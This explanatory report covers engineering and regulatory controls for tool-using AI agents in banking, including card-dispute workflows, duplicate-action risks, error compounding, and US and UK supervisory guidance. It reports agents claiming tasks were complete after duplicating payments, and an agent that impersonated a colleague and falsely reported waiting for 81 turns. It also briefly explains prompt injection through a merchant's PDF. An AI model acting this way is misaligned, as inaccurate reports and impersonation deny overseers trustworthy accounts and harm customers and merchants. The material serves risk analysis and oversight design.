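# Engineering controls for tool-using AI agents in regulated industries

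## How a tool-using agent differs from a fixed predictive model

A fixed predictive model is a trained model whose parameters do not change in use and which returns one output for each input. Banks use such models to score loan applicants. An AI agent is a system in which a language model calls tools and uses their results to choose its next action. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as to read a record or issue a refund, that ordinary software carries out. Regulated industries built most of their controls for fixed predictive models. In banking, *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that the long-standing US rules for validating models assumed bounded scope, stable parameters and decision paths that people could reconstruct afterwards. Each of these assumptions is less reliable for agents, though to different degrees.

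### A default score and a dispute agent

Suppose one bank runs both systems. The first estimates the chance that a loan applicant will fail to repay. Its input x is a row of fields (income, existing debts, missed payments) and its output y is a single number, say 0.04 for a 4% chance of default:

y = f(x)

The function f does not change until the bank replaces it. A tester can run it on thousands of old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows. Its scores can become less accurate as borrowers and the economy change, but the same inputs still produce the same score.

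The second system handles card disputes. When a cardholder objects to a charge, the agent reads the transactions, asks the merchant for documents and credits the customer if the complaint is valid. *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a study sponsored by Mastercard, put the disputed debit and credit card payments charged back to merchants in 2025 at $34 billion.

No single function from input to output describes the dispute agent well. It is a loop, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, give a notation for it that needs only slight simplifying here. At step t there is a history hₜ, which holds the task, every action so far and every result. The model picks the next action from it:

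aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ; θ)

Here π is the language model, θ its parameters, and the sign ~ means "drawn from a probability distribution", so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. If the action is a tool call, software executes it and returns a result rₜ. The history then grows by one entry:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, rₜ)

The plus sign means "append". The loop ends when the model issues a finishing action or the surrounding program stops it. The trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results in one task. Xu and colleagues' notation also has a term for the state of the outside world, which a tool call can change. Computing a default score does not change the loan book, but posting a credit changes the ledger that the agent may read at its next step.

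### One dispute, step by step

A cardholder writes to her bank that a furniture shop charged her $240 for a lamp that never arrived. The orchestrator is the ordinary program that runs the agent's loop, holds its state, sets the permitted order of steps and determines when to stop. It places her message and the bank's instructions in the history and calls the model.

The model first has to classify the message. Under US credit card rules, a request for a receipt alone does not open a dispute, according to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, but an allegation of non-delivery can. The model treats the message as a dispute and calls the tool that lists recent transactions. The result shows two charges of $240 from the same shop, nine days apart.

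The model treats the later charge as the one for the lamp and calls a tool that asks the shop for proof of delivery. This request is the first action with an effect outside the bank, and it is irreversible. The orchestrator stores the history until the shop's PDF arrives four days later, then resumes the loop with the PDF's text added to the history. The PDF is a signed receipt with a street address. The model requests the customer's address on file. The two addresses do not match, so the model proposes a credit of $240.

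The tool call then goes to the gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each call against rules and allows, blocks or holds it. The bank has set the gateway to hold any credit above $100, so an employee reads the file and approves the credit. Software then posts the credit, and the model writes to the customer and finishes.

### What changes when outputs are actions

A wrong loan-default score has no effect until a loan officer or a lending rule acts on it, but a wrong tool call takes effect as soon as the software runs it. The person harmed may not be the bank's customer. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that when an issuer credits a disputed purchase, the merchant bears the loss in practice.

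This can happen even when the model judges the dispute correctly. If the call that posts the $240 credit times out, the credit may have failed, it may have gone through without the confirmation arriving, or the request may still be on its way. The agent can check the ledger, but if no credit appears, it can't tell whether the request failed or is still in transit. If it tries again and the original request then arrives, it will post the credit twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that no policy based on checking alone can avoid this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can stay in transit. In 25,930 runs on six simulated services, leading models told to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of runs when the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the request was still in transit. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when the tools let every request that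 changes something carry an idempotency key, a unique label that the receiving service uses to execute the request at most once. Li injected the faults deliberately, so these are rates given a fault, and a bank with a reliable network would see far fewer duplicates overall. More worrying for a bank, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

Each step's output also becomes input to the next. Suppose the lamp was the earlier of the two $240 charges. The agent then asks the shop about the wrong order, the shop proves that it delivered that order to the right address, and the agent rejects a valid claim. Every step after the second is reasonable given what came before it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found this pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered less than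 a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, but an agent acted on the contradiction in only 7 of those. In one case they retell, an agent in a simulated company needed information from a colleague. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A language model annotated the runs without a human check on a subset, and the runs were mostly question answering with no effect on outside systems. The finding about early errors probably carries over to disputes, but the exact shares may not.

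The number of possible paths grows with every step. With five tools, there are 25 possible sequences after two steps, 15,625 after six and about 95 trillion after twenty, before counting the amounts, dates and names in each call. Most of these sequences are senseless, and an orchestrator can forbid them, as companies largely do. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed systems, 16 of 20 detailed cases used workflows whose order people had set in advance. Even so, nobody can test the remaining paths one by one, and because the model draws its actions from a distribution, one successful run of a case does not guarantee the next. Testers therefore also report pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k independent attempts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, cites a study of 439 agent applications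 in which over 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows and only under 5% to the model-driven planning.

Finally, an agent's decision can depend on free text that outsiders wrote. An applicant can lie about income on a loan form, but a fixed model receives the lie only as a number in the income field. The shop's PDF enters the same history as the bank's instructions, and the agent's model reads both as one sequence. If the PDF contains an instruction to close the case, the model may wrongly follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it can also happen through messages and web pages.

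### Change without retraining

Most agents now in use do not learn in the strict sense, which means changing the model's parameters θ by training on new data. When the dispute agent reads the shop's receipt and changes its plan, only the history hₜ changes. The orchestrator discards that history once the case closes, and the agent handles the next customer with the same model as before. People often describe agents as learning as they go, and Sharma writes of systems that "continuously learn, adapt, and initiate actions in real time", but for most current agents these descriptions confuse a change in the history with a change in the parameters. Fourteen of the 20 cases in *Measuring Agents in Production* used a supplier's model with no further training.

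An agent can also have memory that outlasts a task. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes three places where an agent can hold information: the context (the text the model reads at a given step), an external store, and the weights (the parameters θ). In the Reflexion method, for instance, the model writes a comment on its failed attempt and reads it before the next one, whereas ordinary training would adjust the weights. If the dispute agent notes that a certain shop's receipts are unreliable and reads that note in the next customer's case, the bank's treatment of the shop has changed without a training run that anyone could review. A bank that allows such notes has to control them much as it would control a change to the model. A bank that wipes the history after each case avoids this problem, but its agent will repeat its mistakes.

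The parts around the model can also change. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists four that drift: the model's version, the format of the tools' inputs and results, the protocols that connect them, and reusable packages of agent skills. If the shop's system renames the field that holds the delivery address, the dispute agent may find no address and conclude that nothing was delivered. A default score has dependencies too, but a missing field in a fixed table is much easier to catch.

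In spring 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented a case in its own coding agent, which users had complained for weeks was getting worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the products built on the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the history, so the agent went on acting with less and less record of its reasons. The third was a line in the standing instructions that capped the length of replies, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The programming interface through which other firms reach the models was unaffected. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and at first neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. A bank using the agent would have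 had less information for finding the cause than Anthropic, which had full access to its own system.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model suppliers on what they disclose after release. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names for their models, and five document a way to pin a fixed version. Only two publish a central list showing which version a general name currently points to, and none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests. The scores measure disclosure, not how often undisclosed changes happen. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) provides some evidence that they do happen. Code from one model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which the paper treats as a hint of a silent change. With a single repeat, ordinary randomness in the model's output explains the result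 just as well.

Pinning a model version helps only until the supplier retires it. Suppliers retire models within twelve to eighteen months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), and a newer model may interpret the same instructions differently. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade had broken their workflows. The bank has to revalidate the dispute agent after a change to its model, instructions, tools or stored memory, just as it would revalidate its default score after a change to f.

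### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose a dispute takes 20 steps, each step is right with probability 0.99, and any error spoils the case. The chance that the whole case goes right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so out of 10,000 disputes about 1,800 would contain an error. Now add a check that catches and repairs 80% of errors before the next step uses them. The error that remains at each step is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and

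0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96

which leaves about 390 spoiled cases. In this calculation, a check that repairs four errors in five is worth exactly as much as a model that makes a fifth as many. The same formula gives the length at which success falls to a coin toss. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step: about 69 steps at 0.99 and about 346 at 0.998. Small gains in accuracy per step buy long stretches of reliable work. For now companies mostly keep the chains short. Of the deployed agents surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in, and ten steps at 0.99 succeed about 90% of the time.

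The calculation treats the steps as independent, but they are not, partly because an error at one step makes later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models do a trivial task, adding up numbers from a list over many turns, and planted wrong answers in the history. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect, so it should affect current agents less than those of early 2025. Reasoning does not help in the same way when the history contains false information that looks like any other fact, such as the wrong charge of $240.

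Dependence between errors can also make the success rate higher than the formula predicts. Suppose nine disputes in ten are easy and the agent never errs on them, while on the tenth each step is right only 90% of the time. Average accuracy per step is still 0.99, but the share of cases that go right is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.91, well above the formula's 0.82. A bank that looked only at the total could miss that nearly all the failures fell on one kind of customer. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent errors a useful null model rather than an established law, and cites simulated businesses in which agents either did fine or failed badly, with little in between.

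The 80% repair rate is also an assumption, and a generous one. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Somebody or something flagged a problem in 29 of them, but no response fully removed the error. The typical response changed the next action and kept the false belief behind it. The sample deliberately excludes runs that recovered, so it cannot be used to estimate the true repair rate, but it does show that a problem can be noticed without being repaired. In the same researchers' toy model, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. About a tenth of runs survive 100 steps with no repair, compared with about six in ten if each further step has a 25% chance of clearing the error.

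### What regulation adds

These differences apply to any tool-using agent, such as one that books restaurants. In a regulated industry, the law also imposes duties on a firm for the activities it carries out, whatever software it uses.

The US credit card rule places its duties on the creditor, here the bank that issued the card, and the bank cannot discharge them by pointing to its model supplier. Responsibility is harder to assign within the bank. Safin and Balta (2026) observe in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker grows longer and more opaque as agents act more independently. In the lamp case, the answerable person might be the employee who approved the credit, the manager who set the $100 limit or the team that wrote the instructions, and the bank needs to decide which before anything goes wrong.

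The firm must also produce evidence when asked. If a bank investigates a disputed debit payment and finds no error, it has to report this in writing within three business days and tell the customer they can request the documents it used, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. If an agent handled the investigation, those documents are in its trajectory. A summary the model writes afterwards is a poor substitute, because Li's agents often reported success after paying twice.

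Institutions also limit what each employee may do. A bank clerk, for example, may be able to read one customer's transactions and post small credits, but nothing more. The equivalent for agents is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task requires it. An agent handling a card dispute needs the cardholder's recent transactions for a few days, but not her mortgage file.

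The last duties, those to correct harm, have deadlines. For credit cards, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) gives the bank 30 days to acknowledge a dispute in writing and two full billing cycles, at most 90 days, to resolve it. For debit cards, the bank has 10 business days. It can take up to 45 days if it first credits the customer provisionally, as America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E* explains. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found human-run banks giving provisional credits late, without interest or not at all. An agent that waits for a shop's reply, like the one that waited 81 turns for its colleague, can miss these deadlines without making a wrong tool call. According to the CFPB, a creditor may also correct a credit card error as the customer asserts it, without investigating. A designer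 might use this option for small sums, where it may be cheaper and safer than a long chain of steps.

### The parts around the model

The controls sit in ordinary software around the language model. In the dispute example they connect like this:

```
language model <--> orchestrator --> gateway --> connectors --> bank and
                         ^              ^            |          merchant
                         |              |            |          systems
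                         |              v            |
                         |        human reviewer     |
                         |                           |
                         +--------- results ---------+

audit log: receives entries from every part above
```

- The orchestrator calls the model, keeps the history, and starts the timers that stop a dispute from overrunning its legal deadline.
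- The gateway compares each tool call with the bank's rules, so that a credit of $240 cannot go out on the model's word alone.
- A connector is the software link through which the agent reaches another system, and it presents an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use that system within a stated scope until it expires or someone revokes it.
- The audit log is a protected record from which a third party can reconstruct who or what did an action, when, with what authority and on what data.
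- The human reviewer decides at a checkpoint, a fixed point in the workflow at which a person must approve before the agent continues.

Safin and Balta propose write staging, which would sit between the connector and the bank's ledger. The agent places a change in a draft or pending state, where someone can undo it before it becomes final. The checkpoint can require a person to approve the $240 credit, but whether the bank can take the credit back depends on the ledger. An approved payment to the wrong account is as hard to recover as an unapproved one. The paper offers write staging only as a design. Neither of its two worked examples, both from the public sector, uses the technique, and the paper does not measure how many errors it would prevent. Write staging also works only if the receiving system can hold a change before it becomes final. The bank can hold a credit as pending in its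 own ledger, but it cannot do the same with the message that went to the furniture shop.

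## Bank supervision of models and agents in the US and UK

From 2011 to 2026, US bank examiners judged systems like the default score against the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the agencies replaced the letter with guidance that does not cover agents. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework that does. Twenty days later the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published its own expectations.

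### What SR 11-7 asked of a bank

The agencies defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The default score fits this definition. The agencies saw two sources of risk. A model can be wrong, or a bank can use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as scoring mortgages with a formula built for car loans.

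The dispute agent does not fit the definition well, because its output is a series of actions rather than an estimate. The agencies addressed such cases in a footnote to the 2011 letter, which left approaches too qualitative to count as models outside the guidance but still called for a rigorous control process for them. So even under the old letter, a bank could have argued that its agent was not a model, but it would still have been expected to have controls for it.

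For anything that counted as a model, the agencies asked for an inventory, a check of conceptual soundness, a comparison of outputs with outcomes, ongoing monitoring and independent challenge. All five work for the default score, but they work unevenly for the dispute agent.

The inventory had to list every model in use, under development or recently retired. The default score needs only a short entry giving its purpose, its owner and the current version of f. The dispute agent's behavior depends on the language model's version, the standing instructions, the tools, the gateway's rules and any stored notes, so its entry has to describe the configuration on a given date. The bank needs a new entry whenever one of these parts changes. Suppliers control some of them, so an entry can go out of date without the bank changing anything.

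To check conceptual soundness, a reviewer examines the design and the evidence behind it. For the default score, the reviewer can ask why missed payments count for more than income, and can confirm that the estimated risk rises as missed payments do. The reviewer can't do this for the language model that makes the dispute agent's decisions, because nobody at the bank chose its variables and the supplier holds the training data. The reviewer can still assess the software that constrains the model, for instance whether the orchestrator requires a reply from the shop before the agent refuses a claim, or whether $100 is a sensible limit for a credit that no employee reviews.

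Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the bank gave 10,000 borrowers a score of 4%, about 400 of them should default. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20

so 600 defaults would be ten standard deviations too many. Defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the real test less sharp, but the bank at least learns who repaid.

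In a card dispute, the bank may never learn whether the goods arrived. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may give up, and one who lied to get a refund has no reason to report it. The bank can estimate the agent's error rate by having experienced staff redo a random sample of closed cases. Suppose they redo 400 cases and find errors in 72, or 18%. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a much worse version of the agent from a better one. The same sample is of little use for detecting rare errors. If the agent credits the wrong account once in 1,000 cases, the chance that the sample contains no such error is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%.

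Banks should monitor agents as they do models, but an annual review is too infrequent for agents. The agencies wanted banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often where warranted. A default score can go a year without changing, but a dispute agent could be a different system at every annual review. Between reviews, the bank can monitor more about an agent than about a score, including how often the agent credits customers, how often it repeats a tool call, and how many cases are close to their legal deadline.

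The agencies' term for independent challenge was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who have the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The same principle applies to agents, but it takes much more work to put into practice. A reviewer needs a file of old loans to challenge the default score, but challenging the dispute agent requires working copies of the ledger, the mail system and the channel to merchants, because rerunning cases on the live systems would send real requests to merchants. The reviewer also has to run each case several times.

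The part of the letter that best fits agents covers models that a bank cannot validate properly, for example because it lacks data. The agencies expected senior managers to know about the gap and to respond by restricting the model's use, relying on other approaches or applying "other compensating controls". The gateway's $100 limit and the employee's approval are controls of this kind. They limit the damage from a decision when the bank has no good way to tell beforehand whether it is sound.

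### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the same guidance to national banks in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

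The new definition of a model is narrower, covering only "complex" quantitative methods and excluding simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance no longer sets an annual minimum for reviews, and the timing of validation now depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes. How much attention a model deserves depends on its materiality, which combines the importance of its purpose with the amount of business that depends on it. A large lender's default score is clearly material, so the lender would continue to validate it much as before.

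In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools remain subject to the supervisory expectations that apply to a bank's risks in general.

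A single system can have parts on both sides of this boundary. Suppose the dispute agent calls a fraud score as a tool. The guidance covers the fraud score, which is a model, but not the language model that reads it, which is generative AI. It also excludes the gateway rule that holds credits above $100, because that rule is too simple to count as a model. The agencies still count misuse of a sound model as model risk, so a validator of the fraud score could reasonably ask what the agent does with it, and would then be examining a system that the guidance excludes.

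Some of the new wording would have suited agents better than the old. When a reviewer cannot usefully examine the theory behind a model, the agencies now accept other evidence that the model is sound, such as interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. A bank could still use this approach for its dispute agent.

The guidance is explicitly non-binding, and the agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They still reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC announced that a request for information on agents would follow "in the near future". Almost three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

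### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC addressed agents directly in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Executive Order 14434 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and the OCC uses the new term for the same technologies, so even an ordinary customer service agent counts as SI. The OCC discloses that it used SI tools to prepare the framework's text and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

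The framework is for examiners and creates no binding requirement. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners also should not treat SI as a separate risk category. The chance that the dispute agent credits the wrong account is an operational risk, and the chance that it misses a legal deadline is a compliance risk. The bank has to manage both risks whether or not it uses an agent.

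The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars, and two of them appear under two pillars each. The right-hand column shows how each pillar applies to the dispute agent.

| Pillar | Components | In the dispute agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it credit customers, or only recommend a credit? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What does a wrong credit or a wrong refusal cost, and whom? |
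| Control | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | Which tool calls does the gateway block or hold? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who owns the agent, and who sees its error rate? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can staff take over open disputes if the bank switches it off? |
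| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence is there that the $100 limit still works? |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the components in more detail. Under the first, a bank may record what an agent is for, what it is not for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. This record is close to a specification for the gateway, because the bank could turn much of it directly into rules that software enforces. The statement of purpose for a default score, by contrast, mostly guides the people who use it.

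The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop approves an action before it takes effect, as the employee does with the $240 credit. A human on the loop watches the system and can step in. The second kind requires a "practical ability to intervene", in Morrison Foerster's words, which is a demanding condition. If the agent posts 300 small credits an hour, the person watching has twelve seconds for each, which is enough to stop the agent when something looks badly wrong but not to judge individual cases.

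The framework calls for monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The sample of 400 redone cases measures average performance but, as the arithmetic above shows, misses most rare events. To catch these, the bank needs automatic checks on every case, such as comparing the account that received a credit with the account that paid the charge.

### Classifying the dispute agent

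The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of the decision to act has passed from a person to the system) and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication does not determine the classification. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

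A bank can try this on four systems of its own:

| System | Starts transactions? | Who acts before it takes effect? | Can the bank undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant on a leading language model that drafts internal memos | No | The employee who reads the draft | Yes |
| Default score | No | A loan officer or a lending rule | Partly, by reopening a refused application |
| Dispute agent | Yes | An employee above $100, nobody below | Credits while they are pending; messages to shops, no |
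| Ten-line program that credits every dispute under $500 | Yes | Nobody | Credits while they are pending |

The drafting assistant belongs at the bottom and the ten-line program near the top, even though the assistant's language model may be the most advanced software in the bank. SR 26-2 would probably not count the program as a model, since it is a deterministic rule. The November framework therefore covers a risk that the April guidance leaves out because the program is too simple.

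The OCC supplies an illustrative tiering method and tier definitions with the framework. To place the dispute agent in a tier, a bank can work through the factors that Morrison Foerster lists. The gateway holds anything above $100, so a single error has modest consequences and the agent has high autonomy only below that limit. Some of its actions are easier to reverse than others. It handles sensitive data, since card transactions show where a person shops, travels and sees a doctor. Its decisions are harder to explain than a score, its model comes from outside the bank, and it depends on merchants' systems that the bank does not run. The bank completely controls the remaining factor, the scope of the agent's permissions.

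The small size of each error can make the agent's risk look lower than it is. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 disputes a month, and 6,000 of them are below $100, with an average of $40. The agent then decides $240,000 of disputes a month without employee review. At the error rate calculated earlier for 20 unchecked steps, about 1,090 of those cases would contain an error. No single error would cost a customer or merchant more than $100, but the bank would have treated over a thousand people wrongly in a month. That puts the dispute agent in the upper part of the scale, below a system that can send large sums to outside accounts and well above the drafting assistant.

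It is less clear whether the agent ranks above or below the default score. Wrongly refusing a mortgage does more harm than wrongly refusing $40, but the score has no power to act. The OCC names both consequence and transfer of agency, and leaves the bank to weigh them. The score's lack of power matters much less if a lending rule rejects every applicant above a certain score without a loan officer seeing the file.

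The principle is also circular, because the degree of human oversight helps determine a system's classification, which in turn helps determine how much oversight the system gets. A bank could classify the agent as moderate because an employee approves large credits, and then decide that a moderate system needs only a quick look from that employee. The bank can avoid this by first classifying the agent as if nobody reviewed its work, and then choosing a review that reduces the remaining risk to a level the bank accepts.

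Setting sophistication aside makes sense even though a better model makes fewer mistakes, because the scope of an agent's access tokens, not its job description, limits the harm it can do. The ten-line program can do only what its ten lines allow, while a language model can combine its tools in ways that nobody planned. If the dispute agent's token also opens mortgage files, the bank should classify the agent as a system that can read mortgage files, even if no dispute has ever required one. This gives designers a useful incentive to remove permissions, which lowers the risk without any improvement in the model.

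### The FCA's statement

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. It starts from existing law. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether the firm built or bought its AI system. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

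The FCA also points to the Consumer Duty, the existing UK rule under which firms must not cause "foreseeable harm", must tell consumers what they need to know and must help them work toward their financial goals. Researchers have published the rates at which agents repeat a payment after a lost confirmation and then report success, so a UK bank whose dispute agent did this to customers would have difficulty arguing that the harm was not foreseeable.

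For companies that are not banks, the main question is whether they need the FCA's permission to operate, which UK law calls authorization. The boundary is roughly between informing and acting. An app that shows a user cheaper loans may be outside regulation, while one that arranges the loan, moves money or makes investment decisions may be inside it. Albu's list of activities that may require authorization includes financial advice as well as payment services and credit broking, so a product that only provides information can sometimes need permission too. A product that starts outside the boundary can also cross it as its maker adds functions. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorization, because Parliament sets the boundary.

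This reaches further than the OCC's framework, which covers what examiners look at inside banks, but it is unfinished. In October, PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was planning a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported that on November 30 the FCA set out good and poor practice for firms and called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers. The FCA also plans a policy sprint on agents with firms and technology providers, but there is no date yet.

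### Agents that customers bring

Both regulators also consider agents that the bank neither built nor bought. Suppose the cardholder has a personal agent that reads her statements, finds the two $240 charges and writes to the bank in her name to dispute one of them. The bank's own agent opens the message.

The FCA expects a firm in this position to work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The first two are hard to establish from a message alone. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, distinguishes the identity of the person who grants authority from that of the agent that uses it, and notes that the UK does not currently define the agent's identity. A password doesn't prove that the cardholder is present or that she allowed her agent to do more than read. The bank could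 establish her consent in this case by asking her to confirm the dispute in its own app, but she would lose some of the convenience she wanted from the agent.

Morrison Foerster writes that, under the operational resilience part of the OCC's framework, a bank's arrangements for detecting, containing and recovering from failures may extend to external agents that use its channels. One reason to include them is the number of disputes they could file. A person disputes only the charges she notices and thinks worth the trouble, but a personal agent could query every unfamiliar charge on every statement, and each valid credit card dispute would start the bank's legal deadlines. If a popular agent misread one large merchant's name after an update, thousands of mistaken disputes could arrive within hours. The bank would want a way to slow that agent down without shutting out the customers who use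 it.

The FCA asks firms to consider whether they should accept a payment that an agent has ordered, or one from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, points to the UK's reimbursement rules for payment scams, under which the sending and receiving payment firms each bear half of the loss, up to a total of £85,000. A similar rule for agents would expose each firm to as much as £42,500 per case, and agents can authorize payments far faster than people can. Freshfields suggests that banks share the risk with agent developers by contract in the meantime, but this would not cover a customer's agent if its developer has no contract with the bank.

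Liability is difficult to assign when an agent buys the wrong thing. Suppose the cardholder told her personal agent to buy one lamp, and it bought two. She authorized the agent but not the second purchase, the shop delivered what was ordered, and the bank paid on valid credentials. Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the biggest issues in agent payments include how to settle disputes, who is liable for erroneous transactions, and how users give agents secure consent. The UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators are working on personal agents with the FCA through a joint forum, the DRCF. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to these agents, and in November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what its members expect of the firms that sell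 them.

### Flexible guidance or no standard

Supporters of the US approach point to banks' experience under SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's analysis, recounts that banks spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and organizational structures. It adds that industry feedback and the OCC's own comments indicated that the guidance was being applied more prescriptively than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. The OCC (2026) presented the April change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. In the UK, the banks' trade body UK Finance (2025) argued against premature rules or guidance on agents and for supervision that targets specific areas of uncertainty. The annual review supports their case, because it was a sensible minimum for default scores but would have been wrong from the start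 as a fixed rule for agents.

American Banker's commentary *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 leaves open who governs agents, and that the work falls to every existing department at once, from procurement to internal audit. It asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. UK regulators have critics too. Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Select Committee was not confident that the financial system is prepared for a major AI incident, at a time when more than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI.

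Suppose a US bank releases its dispute agent after it correctly handles 20 old disputes in a trial. An agent that fails one case in twenty would pass such a trial 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so the result is weak evidence of reliability. An examiner cannot fault the bank under SR 26-2, which excludes agents. The November framework gives the examiner good questions about testing but sets no expectation that the bank has failed to meet. If the agent later misses the deadlines for credit card disputes, the bank has broken a binding rule, but by then customers have waited too long for their money. Until that happens, the examiner can rely only on the general prohibition on unsafe or unsound practices, and banks have little guidance on what that prohibition covers for agents.

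The critics are right that banks have no standard to check themselves against before release, but they overstate what banks have lost. SR 11-7 also left each bank to set its own thresholds of acceptable error, and provided only a list of things to do. The November framework provides a similar list for agents, without the same force. It may gain force over time, since SR 11-7 was also only guidance and, according to Orrick, came to be treated as more binding in practice. Morrison Foerster already recommends the framework to banks as a view of what examiners may consider, and a cautious bank will probably prepare answers for all sixteen components, even though the OCC says it doesn't expect this.

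The UK answers the critics' question about accountability more firmly than the US does. Senior managers in the UK are accountable for the AI systems in their areas, whereas under the US framework a bank "may" name an accountable executive. An accountable manager has a personal reason to require that an agent handle more than 20 disputes correctly before customers use it, though accountability alone does not determine how many are enough.

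## The European annex on AI in medicine manufacturing

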